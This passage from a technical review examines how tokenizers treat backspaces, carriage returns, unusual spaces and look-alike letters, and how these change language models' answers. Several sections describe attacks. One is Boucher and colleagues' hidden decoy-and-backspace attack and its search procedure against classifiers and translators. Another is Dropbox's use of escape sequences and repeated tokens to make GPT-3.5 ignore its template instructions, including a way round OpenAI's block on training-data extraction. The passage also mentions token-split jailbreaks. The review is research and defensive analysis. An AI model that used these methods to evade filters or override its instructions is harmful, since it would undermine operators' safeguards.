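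The leftover letter can also turn one word into another. Suppose someone stores "pay now" with a decoy l and a backspace after the p. A terminal shows "pay now", but BERT-style cleaning removes the backspace and keeps the l, so the text becomes "play now". Neither a later scan for control characters nor a spelling checker will find anything wrong.

These tokenizers handle delete (U+007F) the same way as backspace, but most terminals ignore it and still show the letter before it. Stripping the delete character therefore usually leaves the text that the reader saw.

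BERT's code and SentencePiece's default rule both replace a carriage return with a space, so "Goodbye World", a carriage return and "Hello" become "Goodbye World Hello". The byte-level patterns keep the carriage return as a separate piece, because GPT-4's word rule excludes line endings. Either way, the model receives the text that a terminal would have overwritten.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

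These traces show what reaches a model but not whether it matters. Models with different tokenizers usually also differ in size, training text and much else, so comparing existing models doesn't answer that question. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that were as alike as possible apart from the tokenizer. Each had about a billion parameters, not counting the table that converts token numbers into the model's internal values, and trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Where two vocabularies shared a token, both models started with the same values for it.

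The test began with 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, plus two sets on arithmetic and science with 64 questions between them. The researchers kept questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. Native speakers then translated the 40 questions and altered them in ways that occur in real text, which gave nearly 5,000 test items in all. The score for each alteration is the relative drop in accuracy:

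relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 95% to 76% has a drop of 0.20. A negative value means the model did better on the altered text.

The paper sorts the tokenizers into four groups by how they treat white space. The table adds the drops for two changes to ordinary spaces in English. One removes spaces from the question, and the other, a "spaced" style, appears to separate the letters of each word. For groups with several tokenizers, the table gives the lowest and highest drop.

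| Treatment | What the tokenizer does | Tokenizers | Spaces removed | "Spaced" style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | turns tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces into one space | mBERT (the multilingual BERT), XGLM | 0.13–0.24 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Learned | keeps each run of white space together when splitting; training decides which runs become tokens | Aya, BLOOM, Comma, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Tekken, TokenMonster | 0.12–0.21 | 0.53–0.72 |
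| Manual | as "learned", but developers define the tokens for runs of various lengths | Gemma 2, Phi-3 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.64–0.68 |
| Individual | gives every white-space character its own token | GPT-2 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The last of the 14, ByT5, reads raw bytes and has no separate treatment for white space. Its drops were 0.18 and 0.69.

The ranges overlap so much that the treatment of white space doesn't predict how well a model handles a spacing error. mBERT and XGLM both normalise white space, yet one had the largest drop when spaces were removed and the other had one of the smallest. This is not surprising, because normalising a run of spaces can't restore a missing one. The tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size, splitting pattern and training text, and Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge they can't attribute a difference to any single design choice.

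A model whose tokenizer reduces every run of white space to one space can't recover the indentation of program code or the layout of a diagram. One example was a methane molecule drawn with letters, dashes and vertical bars. Only the models with the Llama and GPT-2 tokenizers, which both keep white space, recognised it. Other models whose tokenizers keep white space failed, so preserving the layout was not enough.

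The paper's example doesn't support its further claim that trivial differences in white space can cause a catastrophic loss of performance in technical notation. All 14 models understood the unit m^3 in plain form. Eight still did when it was written in LaTeX, a markup language for formulae, and only two did after the researchers added braces. Adding spaces inside the braces left the number at two, so the markup caused the losses.

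### What the Unicode results show about NFKC

The largest drops came from Unicode styling, which replaces ordinary letters with look-alikes such as full-width, circled or superscript characters. The drop averaged 0.53 across the 14 models but was 0.11 for XGLM, the only one that uses NFKC normalisation.

The results for individual styles make it likely that NFKC is the reason. On full-width letters, XGLM dropped by 0.07 and the other 13 models by between 0.51 and 0.73. On upside-down text, which NFKC can't convert back, XGLM had the worst result of all, at 0.87. If its tokenizer were more robust for some other reason, XGLM should have had an advantage there too.

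The full-width result is the closest the study comes to testing an unusual space, because NFKC turns full-width letters into ordinary ones by the same kind of rule that turns U+3000 into U+0020. But it is a poor estimate of the effect of a changed space, because full-width styling replaces every letter in a passage, while "pay now" with an ideographic space keeps all its normal letters. The 0.73 drop for mBERT also shows that BERT-style cleaning cannot replace NFKC, since it replaces unusual spaces with ordinary ones but leaves full-width letters unchanged.

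Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or amount of training. Their controlled test supports the claim about size, since models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer had similar drops on Unicode styling (0.57, 0.59 and 0.60).

The results for already released models are less clear. Across 20 of them, the average drop on Unicode styling was 0.46, somewhat smaller than the 0.53 for the experimental models. In the Qwen 3 family, the drop was 0.52 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.30 with 8 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it was 0.59 with 1 billion and 0.47 with 8 billion. The larger versions probably also had more or better training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size. They suggest that training can reduce the damage without any change to the tokenizer, and that results from small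 experimental models may overstate the risk for the much larger ones now in use.

The benchmark includes zero-width characters and look-alike letters, but it reports no separate result for no-break or thin spaces, or for backspaces.

### Changing the split and nothing else

An unusual space changes both the characters the model receives and where the tokenizer splits the text. Researchers can test the second effect separately, because most strings have many valid splits. A tokenizer that normally produces "now" as one token usually also has tokens for "n" and "ow", so researchers can give the model those two tokens without changing the text. The usual split is called canonical and the others non-canonical.

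Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three chat models on six tasks in 27 languages. They replaced the canonical tokenization of the whole prompt, including the answer choices, except for the system prompt and special tokens. In one condition, they picked tokenizations at random from all the valid ones and averaged the results of five draws. In the other, they split the text into single characters. The table gives the average relative loss in score.

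| Model | Average score, canonical split | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random splits lowered Llama's average score from about 64 to about 49, although every letter and space stayed the same. Scores generally fell further as the pieces got smaller, and they fell less in English than in most other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi also cite an earlier English-only study in which chat models kept most of their performance under heavily altered splits. Further training on text with varied splits reduced the losses, and even training on English alone helped in other languages.

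These figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what one unusual space would do. The researchers changed how the whole prompt was split into tokens, whereas a no-break space in "pay now" changes the split at one point and leaves both words whole. A decoy letter causes more of the kind of damage they measured, because it breaks a common word into fragments such as "ak" and "re". It also changes the spelling, which they held constant.

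Deliberately chosen token splits are a separate risk. Ghosh and Jyothi describe work showing that an attacker can get a harmful English request past a model's safety training by choosing how it is split into tokens. The attacker has to supply those tokens directly. Someone typing into a chat can change the tokenizer's split only by changing the characters.

Splits also vary in ordinary text, since tokenizers cut rare words into several tokens. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, examined whether models make more mistakes on inputs with more of these broken words. They devised several scores for how badly a tokenizer had cut a text, and compared the scores of inputs that a model got right and wrong, using four models on seven tasks. The best score, which takes into account how predictable each fragment was from the words before it, was significantly higher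 for inputs the model got wrong in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes how the tokenizer splits words. Rare words may be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to the split, and long inputs contain more broken words. A plain count of input tokens was already significant in 12 of the 28 combinations. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation and describe bad tokenization as a weak cause of errors.

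They also give an example in which Phi-3.5-mini misjudged a statement about ostriches when it contained "bury", which the tokenizer splits in two, but judged it correctly when it contained "hide", which stays whole. The two words also differ in meaning, so we can't tell from this example whether the split or the meaning caused the error.

Neither study replaced an ordinary space with another kind or inserted a control character. A direct test would give a model "pay now" in three forms: with an ordinary space and the usual split, with an ordinary space forced into a piece of its own, and with a no-break space. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the split. Comparing the last two would measure the effect of the character itself, provided the tokenizer splits both in the same places, as GPT-2's pattern does.

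## Measured effects of deletion characters

Three sets of experiments, published between 2021 and 2024, measured how backspaces or carriage returns in the input affect language software. Performance usually fell, but no model behaved as though it had carried out a deletion. Decoy letters left in the text explain most of the damage, except where hundreds of characters were inserted, in which case repetition explains most of it. The models tested are now old, and nobody appears to have published a test of deletion characters on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

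### Up to five decoys in a sentence

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues tested their four classes of change on five language tasks, with a perturbation budget of zero to five changes per input. Each deletion change was a decoy character followed by a backspace. The decoy could be any printable ASCII character, including digits and punctuation marks.

The researchers didn't leave the position of the decoys to chance. For each input, a search program took these steps:

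1. It made 32 versions of the text, with decoys in random places.
2. It sent each version to the model and scored how far the output had moved from the original answer, or towards a chosen wrong answer.
3. It combined versions into new ones and kept a new version if it scored at least as well as the old one.
4. After at most ten rounds, it kept the best version.

That makes about 350 attempts per input. Boucher (2024) explains in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, that the published curves average the best version found for each input. The results therefore show how much harm an attacker can do with repeated attempts. A stray backspace in a pasted log will usually do less harm than this, and a longer search could do more.

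The table compares deletions with zero-width characters on the five open-source models.

| Task | Model | Inputs | Zero-width characters | Decoy and backspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating English into French | Facebook's Fairseq model | 500 | worse | worse |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa | 500 | worse | worse |
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's classifier | 250 | no effect | worse |
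| Finding names of people, places and organisations | a version of BERT | 500 | no effect | worse |
| Classifying emotions | DistilBERT | 500 | no effect | worse |

Deletions harmed all five models, and the harm grew with the budget. The paper plots most of these results as curves and gives few exact values for deletions alone. In one exception, a toxicity detector rated the paper's example insult 96.8% toxic in its clean form and 8.2% toxic with five decoys and backspaces added. Deletions, look-alikes and reorderings reduced the performance of IBM's classifier by up to 75%, a figure that covers all three classes.

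In another series, the program tried to force a particular answer. With a budget of five, it succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases on the sentence-pair task, 90.2% on names and 79.2% on emotions. These figures are for the most successful class of change, so the rates for deletions may be lower. The criteria for success were also loose. On the sentence-pair task, about a third of the attempts succeeded with no change at all, because the target was sometimes the correct answer. On names, an attempt counted as a success if one output token had the target label.

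In one translation example, the researchers hid decoys in the words "really" and "nation" in an English sentence that called something a must for our nation. The French translation of the clean sentence was accurate. The translation of the altered sentence had an invented word in place of "really" and translated "nation" as "la naissance de l'amour" (the birth of love).

Commercial systems were also vulnerable, but the tests used only 20 sentences each for Google Translate and Microsoft's translation service, and 50 for Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. Sentences altered for one translation service also lowered the quality of the other's output, so an attacker could prepare a text on one system and use it against another.

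### Why IBM's classifier ignored zero-width characters

Boucher and colleagues offered two explanations for why zero-width characters didn't affect three of the models. The characters might have been in the training data, or, more likely for IBM's classifier, the tokenizer discarded them. The table supports the tokenizer explanation. IBM built its classifier on BERT, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT with the same kind of tokenizer. BERT's cleaning code removes zero-width characters, so these models received the original sentence, whereas RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer keeps the characters.

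The same code drops the backspace but leaves the decoy letter, so the backspace had no effect on the result in these three models. The attack in effect inserted up to five typing errors where they did the most harm. The models would have made the same mistakes if the errors had been visible.

For the translation model and RoBERTa, the experiment can't separate the effect of the decoy from that of the backspace, because the researchers never tested the decoys alone. When they carried out the deletions, drew the text as an image and read it back with character-recognition software, the deletion attacks no longer worked on the translation model. This result is consistent with the decoys having caused the damage.

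The paper also compares its attacks with five older methods that visibly change text by misspelling words or replacing them with synonyms. With a budget of ten, the success rates were similar, as one would expect if a deletion attack is mainly a misspelling attack that hides the misspellings.

### An extra letter before every character of a program

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* tests a much heavier use of backspaces on three of OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers took 300 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding, each with a description and a correct JavaScript solution. They altered only the solution and asked the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the code matched the description.

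In this study, the budget is the number of deletions as a percentage of the characters in the program. To make a deletion, the researchers put the letter "a" and a backspace in front of a character, starting at the beginning of the code. With a budget of 20%, a program of 500 characters gains 100 of these pairs, one before each of its first 100 characters. With a budget of 100%, it gains 500 pairs and triples in length. Even the lowest budget is therefore far above the five decoys that Boucher and colleagues allowed.

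The table gives the percentage of correct answers for deletions.

| Budget | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 60.33 | 34.67 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 42.67 | 19.00 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 27.33 | 17.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 24.33 | 13.67 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 15.33 | 11.33 | 1.33 |

Across the five budgets, the older GPT-3.5 model was correct in 510 of 1,500 cases, the newer one in 287 and GPT-4o in 14. Deletions lowered accuracy more than any other class for both GPT-3.5 models. With zero-width characters, the older model was correct in 819 cases and the newer one in 866. This difference is consistent with a decoy letter doing more harm than an invisible character, but each deletion also added two characters, while each zero-width change added one.

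Every program matched its description, so the correct answer was always "Yes", and software that printed "Yes" without reading anything would have scored 100%. These percentages therefore don't measure how well the models understood the code. The perfect scores on clean code are equally consistent with good comprehension and with a tendency to answer "Yes". A lower score shows that the model answered "No" more often, but doesn't show why.

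The study also reports a confidence score, but it mostly repeats the percentage of correct answers. The API, the interface through which programs use the model, returns the probability of each token in the answer. The researchers averaged these probabilities for correct answers and counted every wrong answer as −100, however confident the model was. GPT-4o's score is below zero, so it can't be read as a probability. The score also leaves out the probability of each "No", which might have shown whether GPT-4o was certain or close to undecided.

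### What GPT-4o's "No" could mean

GPT-4o's results were nearly the same across all four classes and all five budgets. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added fixed rules that detect special characters and make the model answer "No". They did not test this, and they acknowledge that their design can't show why the model gave that answer.

At least three other explanations are possible. GPT-4o may have misread the code. It may have detected the odd characters and answered cautiously, without following a fixed rule. Or it may have evaluated the stored text literally. A program with a stray "a" and a control character before each of its first hundred characters won't run, so it doesn't solve the described problem. In that case, "No" is a reasonable answer and the study's scoring is wrong.

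Two results count against the idea that GPT-4o followed a fixed rule of answering "No" to any program containing a backspace. It still answered "Yes" to 14 programs with deletions, including four with the maximum number. It was also less confident on clean code, averaging about 81% compared with 93% to 96% for the GPT-3.5 models, so a smaller disturbance might have been enough to change its answer from "Yes" to "No".

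The paper also credits the supposed guardrails with eliminating false positives, where a model approves code it should reject. The experiment included no code that should have been rejected, so it could not measure false positives. Adding programs that don't match their descriptions and letting the model explain its answer would distinguish between most of these explanations.

Whichever of these applies, someone who runs a code-review assistant faces much the same practical problem. A developer sees correct code in a terminal, the assistant rejects it, and neither the displayed code nor the assistant's one-word answer shows why.

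### Real backspaces and typed escape sequences

Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023), security engineers at Dropbox, tested whether a user could make a model ignore text by putting a run of control characters after it. In *Don't you (forget NLP)*, they put such runs between two simple questions and sent the combined text to GPT-3.5.

The results depend on whether the text contains a real backspace or its visible escape sequence. In a JSON message, `\b` stands for the real backspace and `\\b` for the visible sequence. Python makes the same distinction, so `len("\b")` is 1 and `len(r"\b")` is 2.

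| Text between the questions | Form in the JSON message | Copies | Questions GPT-3.5 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| carriage return | `\r` | 1 | both |
| carriage return | `\r` | 350 | only the second |
| backspace | `\b` | up to 4,000 | both |
| visible backslash and b | `\\b` | 450 | only the second |

About 4,000 real backspaces, nearly as many as the model's input could hold, had no apparent effect. The visible escape sequence did have an effect, but it contains no control character, so a filter that searched for U+0008 would have missed the harmful message and matched only the harmless one.

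Breitenbach and colleagues describe both forms as encodings of a control character, which hides this difference. They also write that ChatGPT's web page seemed to recognise a typed `\b` as a backspace, but they report that the page sent it as `\\b`, so the model received two visible characters. Removing every `\b` from users' messages would damage Windows file paths such as `C:\backup` and the many search patterns that use `\b` to mark a word boundary.

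### Evidence that the model did not delete anything

The Dropbox results are evidence against the engineers' initial suspicion that GPT-3.5 dropped the first question because the control characters overwrote it. The first question was 54 characters long, so 54 backspaces would have erased it, but thousands of real ones did not. Adding 350 carriage returns in a row changed GPT-3.5's response and adding one did not, although both would have the same effect in a terminal.

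A longer experiment provides stronger evidence. The engineers used a template like one a company might put around a customer's question, with instructions to answer only from a supplied text and to give a set "I don't know" reply if the answer wasn't there. The instructions and the text took up 331 characters before the question. They then put increasing numbers of the visible escape sequence in front of six questions.

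With 331 copies of the deletion sequence, GPT-3.5 still followed its instructions and gave the set reply to a question about a film. If the model had treated each copy as a deletion, 331 would have erased the instructions, including the wording of the set reply. At 587 copies, the next number tested, it answered the film question from its own knowledge. A question about the supplied text failed at 1,355 copies, and one about the meaning of life failed at 2,379. Deletion would have produced the same threshold for all three questions.

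With the largest number of copies, 3,831, some answers were unrelated to the question. GPT-3.5 answered one question with digits of pi and another with a discussion of a cubic polynomial. Erasing the instructions would not explain this either, because the question came after the escape sequences and should have remained intact.

These experiments were small. The engineers ran the published script on a single day in June 2023, and it sent each request once, at the model's least random setting. They also report that the method failed on a version of GPT-4 with a context window of about 8,000 tokens, but worked on one with a window of about 32,000 after more than 10,000 copies. The exact thresholds are therefore of little use today.

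### Repetition as the better explanation

In *Bye Bye Bye*, Dropbox's follow-up, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) replaced the escape sequences with ordinary words. They report that an everyday noun, repeated 16,000 times between the same two questions, also made GPT-3.5 ignore the first question. Repeating another common word 3,500 times within the template produced an answer unrelated to the question. Neither word is related to deletion, and they now attribute the effect to repeated tokens.

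The way a language model combines information makes this plausible. At each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight and takes a weighted average of their contents. The weights add up to 1, so many copies of one token take weight away from everything else. If the earlier text has k tokens with scores s₁ to sₖ, and n copies of a repeated token each have the score s, the earlier text receives this share of the total weight:

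share = (e^s₁ + … + e^sₖ) ÷ (e^s₁ + … + e^sₖ + n·e^s)

When all the scores are equal, this reduces to k ÷ (k + n), so an earlier text of 60 tokens receives about 12% of the weight with 450 copies after it and about 1.5% with 4,000. Real scores are unequal, but if they stay within fixed limits, the share still approaches zero as n grows.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues proved a more general version of this in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). As the number of copies of a token grows, the model's internal representation of the last copy approaches its representation of that token alone. They saw this in the first attention layer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 500 copies.

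They also found that repeated tokens attract more attention than their number alone would explain. Many language models put a lot of attention on the first token of any input, which helps them produce fluent text. The first layer marks that token, and a few units in a later layer amplify it. The first layer marks a long run of identical tokens in the same way, so the later units amplify the whole run. When the researchers switched off those units in Llama 2, the abnormally large values shrank.

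The work by Yona and colleagues doesn't prove what caused the Dropbox results. They studied Llama and Mistral models, whose internals are public, and focused mainly on the failure that occurs when a user asks a model to repeat a word. Dropbox tested GPT-3.5, whose internals are not public, and put a new question after the repeated text.

Repetition also doesn't fully explain one Dropbox result. If any repeated token can drown out a question, 4,000 real backspaces should have done so, but they didn't. OpenAI's software may have removed them before they reached the model, or that token may attract little attention. The published results don't establish which explanation is right, but the number of copies can't be the only factor. A real backspace was the least effective of the characters Dropbox reports in detail.

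Academic researchers showed that repeated tokens could also make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, and OpenAI then began to refuse messages with long runs of a single token. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood got around this block by repeating a sequence of two tokens. GPT-3.5 reproduced parts of a software manual, and GPT-4 reproduced a passage from Genesis. OpenAI extended its block within days of their report. Yona and colleagues later disrupted open models with groups of similar tokens that never repeat exactly, so a check for exact repetition can miss such inputs.

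### The nearest tests on newer models

No published experiment shows how current models handle decoy letters and backspaces. Such an experiment could use garak or TextAttack, two open-source programs for testing models that both include backspace attacks based on the 2021 study.

The closest recent evidence concerns variation selectors rather than deletion characters. Variation selectors are invisible code points that specify which version of a symbol to display. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) added one, two or three of them after every character of problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The paper calls them control characters, but Unicode doesn't put them in its control-character category (Cc), and they don't hide neighbouring text.

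With one selector after each character, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% for Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 94.4% to 88.5% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. With three, accuracy fell to 2.2% for Qwen and 70.6% for DeepSeek. Some models can therefore recover the meaning of badly damaged text, but results vary too much between models to assume that a newer one will do the same.

In a variant more directly relevant to decoys, the researchers inserted a visible capital "A" after every character instead of a selector, and Qwen's accuracy fell to 3.2%. Two A's after each character did less harm than one. The tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with the neighbouring letter into one token, which concealed the real letter. This anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced each character into its own token.

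A decoy letter before a backspace can merge with a real letter in the same way. The GPT-3.5 models in the code experiment used GPT-4's splitting pattern, which allows a control character before a run of letters. If an "a" and a backspace are inserted before each letter of "for", one piece contains a backspace, the real f and the next decoy. The f and the decoy can then become the single token "fa". This may partly explain why deletions did more harm than zero-width characters, but nobody has checked.

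Zhuo and colleagues also measured the effect of splitting words into characters without adding any. Qwen3-32B still solved 93.0% of the problems, down from 95.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 88.3%, down from 93.6%. The smallest Qwen3 model fell further, from 58.9% to 24.0%. For large models, most of the loss in these tests therefore came from the added characters. If the same is true of decoy letters, a tokenizer that splits words better will help only a little.

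Regular noise was easier to handle than varied noise. Qwen solved 67.1% of the problems when the researchers used the same selector throughout, and 2.2% when they drew at random from all 256. The code experiment used the same decoy letter every time, while Boucher and colleagues varied theirs, so a model that copes with the first pattern may still fail on the second. The same noise also did more harm when the researchers lengthened the prompt by putting irrelevant background text, with noise of its own, before the problem.

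Telling the model to remove the noise recovered part of the lost accuracy. With one selector after each character and Qwen's step-by-step "thinking" mode off, this instruction raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. Adding a worked example of the removal raised it to 78.8%, still below the 94.1% the same model reached on clean text.

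## Measured effects of changed spaces

Adding an ordinary space to a text, or putting a space just before a model's answer, can change what language software does, and researchers have measured both effects. They have done much less work on replacing U+0020 with a space variant, which is the change a reader is least likely to notice. Papers often call all of these "whitespace" changes, so it is easy to apply a result about one to another by mistake.

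### Four changes to a space

The table uses "pay now" again, with a code point in square brackets for each space.

| Change | Example | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary space | pay[0020][0020]now | usually nothing on a web page, which collapses the run; a wider gap in a terminal or text editor |
| Space inside a word | pay[0020]n[0020]ow | a gap that looks like a typing error |
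| Space at the start or end of a prompt | pay[0020]now[0020] | nothing at the end; at most a small indent at the start |
| Space variant in place of U+0020 | pay[2009]now | usually nothing, except for wide variants such as the em space |

The first three changes use only U+0020, so a filter that looks for unusual code points will miss them. One edit can also combine two changes. For example, inserting a hair space into a word both splits the word and introduces a space variant. A reader may mistake the narrow gap for loose letter spacing.

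### Extra spaces between and inside words

The most detailed results for additional ordinary spaces come from tests of detectors, programs that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. They collected human writing from news, academic, creative and film-review sources, and had GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 write texts from keywords in that writing. They then altered the machine-written texts in seven ways, including widening the gaps between words.

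For a text with N gaps and a chosen rate of θ per cent, the program makes k random picks:

k = the larger of 1 and θN ÷ 100, rounded down

It adds one ordinary space each time it picks a gap, and it can pick the same gap more than once. At a rate of 20%, a text with 400 gaps gets 80 extra spaces, which widen about 73 different gaps. These spaces are too few and too scattered to cause the repetition effect that Dropbox's engineers saw with hundreds of carriage returns in a row.

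The paper's main text gives a rate of about 20% and mentions both added and deleted spaces, but its appendix describes only additions. If the program also deleted spaces, some words ran together, and the results combine the effects of adding and deleting spaces.

The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. The table shows the scores of the five detectors that need no training on labelled examples, first on clean text and then on text with extra spaces.

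| Detector | Telugu | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 83.5 → 65.3 | 61.8 → 61.8 | 84.1 → 74.9 |
| Binoculars | 86.2 → 56.6 | 76.0 → 76.0 | 89.9 → 81.3 |
| Log-Likelihood | 84.9 → 71.9 | 75.6 → 67.6 | 80.4 → 67.6 |
| Log-Rank | 83.6 → 72.0 | 77.0 → 77.0 | 77.9 → 65.7 |
| LRR | 55.1 → 63.6 | 77.7 → 77.7 | 47.1 → 46.8 |

In Telugu, Binoculars lost almost 30 points and ended close to chance. All five detectors use the probabilities that a small Qwen model assigns to each token. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, and an extra space in an odd place is hard to predict, so it probably makes the text look more human. LRR was already close to chance on clean Telugu and Tamil text, so changes in its scores there mean little.

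The Hindi results look wrong. Log-Likelihood and Log-Rank are computed from the same model's predictions on the same text, and LRR is a ratio of the two. If extra spaces lowered the Log-Likelihood score by 8 points, the other two scores should have changed at least slightly. Instead, the scores for Log-Rank, LRR, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on Hindi text with extra spaces match, to two decimal places, scores that the paper reports elsewhere for clean text. Clean-text results may have ended up in the wrong table, so these figures are not evidence that the detectors resist extra spaces in Hindi.

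The other three detectors, which Devalla and colleagues trained on labelled texts, kept an AUROC of at least 98.6 in every language. But in Tamil, extra spaces lowered the F1 of one of them, XLM-RoBERTa-Large, from 94.2 to 71.7, although its AUROC was still 99.97. It ranked the texts almost perfectly, but F1 also depends on the threshold between "human" and "machine", which was in the wrong place for these texts.

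Extra spaces may not have caused that fall. XLM-RoBERTa's standard tokenizer collapses a run of spaces into one, so the detector should have received the same tokens as before. The researchers set aside only 20 validation examples per class for this model, and a cut-off based on so few can easily be wrong.

These results concern detectors, most of which measure how predictable a text is. An extra space that lowers a text's predictability score may not affect a chat model's answer to a question about that text.

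The nearest evidence on the effect of a space inside a word comes from the "spaced" style that Altıntaş and colleagues tested. That style appears to separate all the letters, so it can't show what one stray space does. A space inside a word is also the change readers are most likely to notice and correct.

### Spaces where the prompt meets the answer

A space at the end of a prompt changes which token the answer can begin with. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", a model can continue with a token that contains both a space and the letter B. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, the model has to produce B alone, although the finished text looks the same.

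*Mind the Gap* measured this difference on multiple-choice questions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports an accuracy of 61.47% when the space was separate from the answer letter and 63.93% when the two formed one token. The joined form also brought the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, reducing the calibration error from 2.58 to 0.50. The gain appeared with most other prompt layouts:

| Layout | Space separate | Space joined to the answer |
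|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.07 | 64.18 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 62.21 | 62.21 |
| Space in the list of options | 61.89 | 63.25 |
| Choices before the question | 44.52 | 48.02 |

With numbers, the space made no difference because the tokenizer always separates a space from the digit after it, so both versions gave the model the same final token. According to the paper, the space had a larger effect than changing the option labels or their order. But moving the choices before the question had a far larger effect and lowered the score by about 17 points.

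Many programs restrict a model's answer to a fixed list, such as the numbers 1 to 5, by blocking every token that would lead to anything else. If the developer writes the list without leading spaces, the program also blocks answers that begin with a space. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) tested whether this matters.

The researchers tested a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models rated how similar two words or two sentences were, judged whether two Quora questions were duplicates, and judged whether messages to a chatbot were toxic. The researchers drew 4,000 problems equally from these four tasks and varied the answer format, such as whole numbers, decimals, or true or false. They also varied whether answers began with a space or a newline, and whether numbers were written as digits or words. They compared the resulting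 1.28 million answers with human labels.

The abstract reports a gain of 5% to 10% from leading white space. The detailed results differ by family, and the table includes figures for choosing the larger model for comparison.

| Family | Leading space | Leading newline | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.320 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.096 | 0.390 | 0.048 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.093 |
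| Phi 3 | 0.034 | −0.110 | 0.069 |

A positive figure means that the change was associated with better agreement with human labels. For Gemma and Qwen, the figure for a leading space was larger than the figure for using the bigger model. The paper calls these figures correlations but also discusses them as if they were changes in the models' scores, so they are more useful for comparing the changes than for estimating the size of a gain. A space made little further difference once the answer started on a new line, so the effects of the space and the newline can't be added together.

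Hamilton and Mimno explain the gain by how often each token appears in training. In a 16-gigabyte sample of public training text, tokens with a leading space were 2.5 to 2.7 times as common as the same tokens without one for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers. For Phi's tokenizer the ratio was only 1.66, which fits with Phi's weak response. A model forced to use the rarer token may have learned less about it.

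They also compared the lists of numbers that represent each token inside Llama 3.1. On a scale where 1 means two lists point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated, twins averaged 0.369 in the smaller model and 0.386 in the larger one, compared with 0.016 and 0.008 for random pairs. The models therefore treat "culture" with and without a leading space as related, but not as the same word.

This explanation fits words better than digits. The tokenizers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, like the one in *Mind the Gap*, split a space from a following digit, so the digit's token is the same with or without the space. Yet in the paper's opening example, Llama 3.1 answered a question with a different digit when the allowed answers were listed with leading spaces. A rarer digit token can't have caused that change, though the space itself may have. Hamilton and Mimno acknowledge that they haven't shown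 what causes the gain.

Most of these effects concern developers more than users. In a chat program, a template puts a marker between the user's message and the model's reply, so a trailing space in the message doesn't come right before the reply. A trailing space matters more when it is at the end of a developer's template.

### What prompt-formatting studies can tell us

Worries about spaces in prompts come partly from research on formatting in general. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) compared layouts that mean the same to a human reader and found large differences in performance. Each layout combines formatting choices. For example, "Passage: … Answer: Yes" might become "Passage: …; Answer: Yes", which changes both punctuation and spacing. The overall differences therefore don't show how much spacing alone contributes.

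In 2024, Salinas and Morstatter reported that adding a space at the end of a prompt can change a model's answer. This is an effect of spaces at the start or end of a prompt, and the changed answers are not necessarily worse.

Later work confirms that single characters can matter, but it does not show that spaces do. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) tried about thirty characters as the separator between examples in a prompt. In one series, the score was 82.06 with an exclamation mark, 76.25 with a newline and 64.21 with a closing bracket. That series did not include an ordinary space or any space variant.

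### Space variants as hidden marks

Most direct work on space variants aims instead to hide a mark in a text so that its owner can recognise it later. The simplest method, WhiteMark, replaces ordinary spaces with the three-per-em space, U+2004. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) points out that a program can identify a marked text with certainty if the original contained an ordinary space and no U+2004. Anyone editing the text has to change every space to remove the mark.

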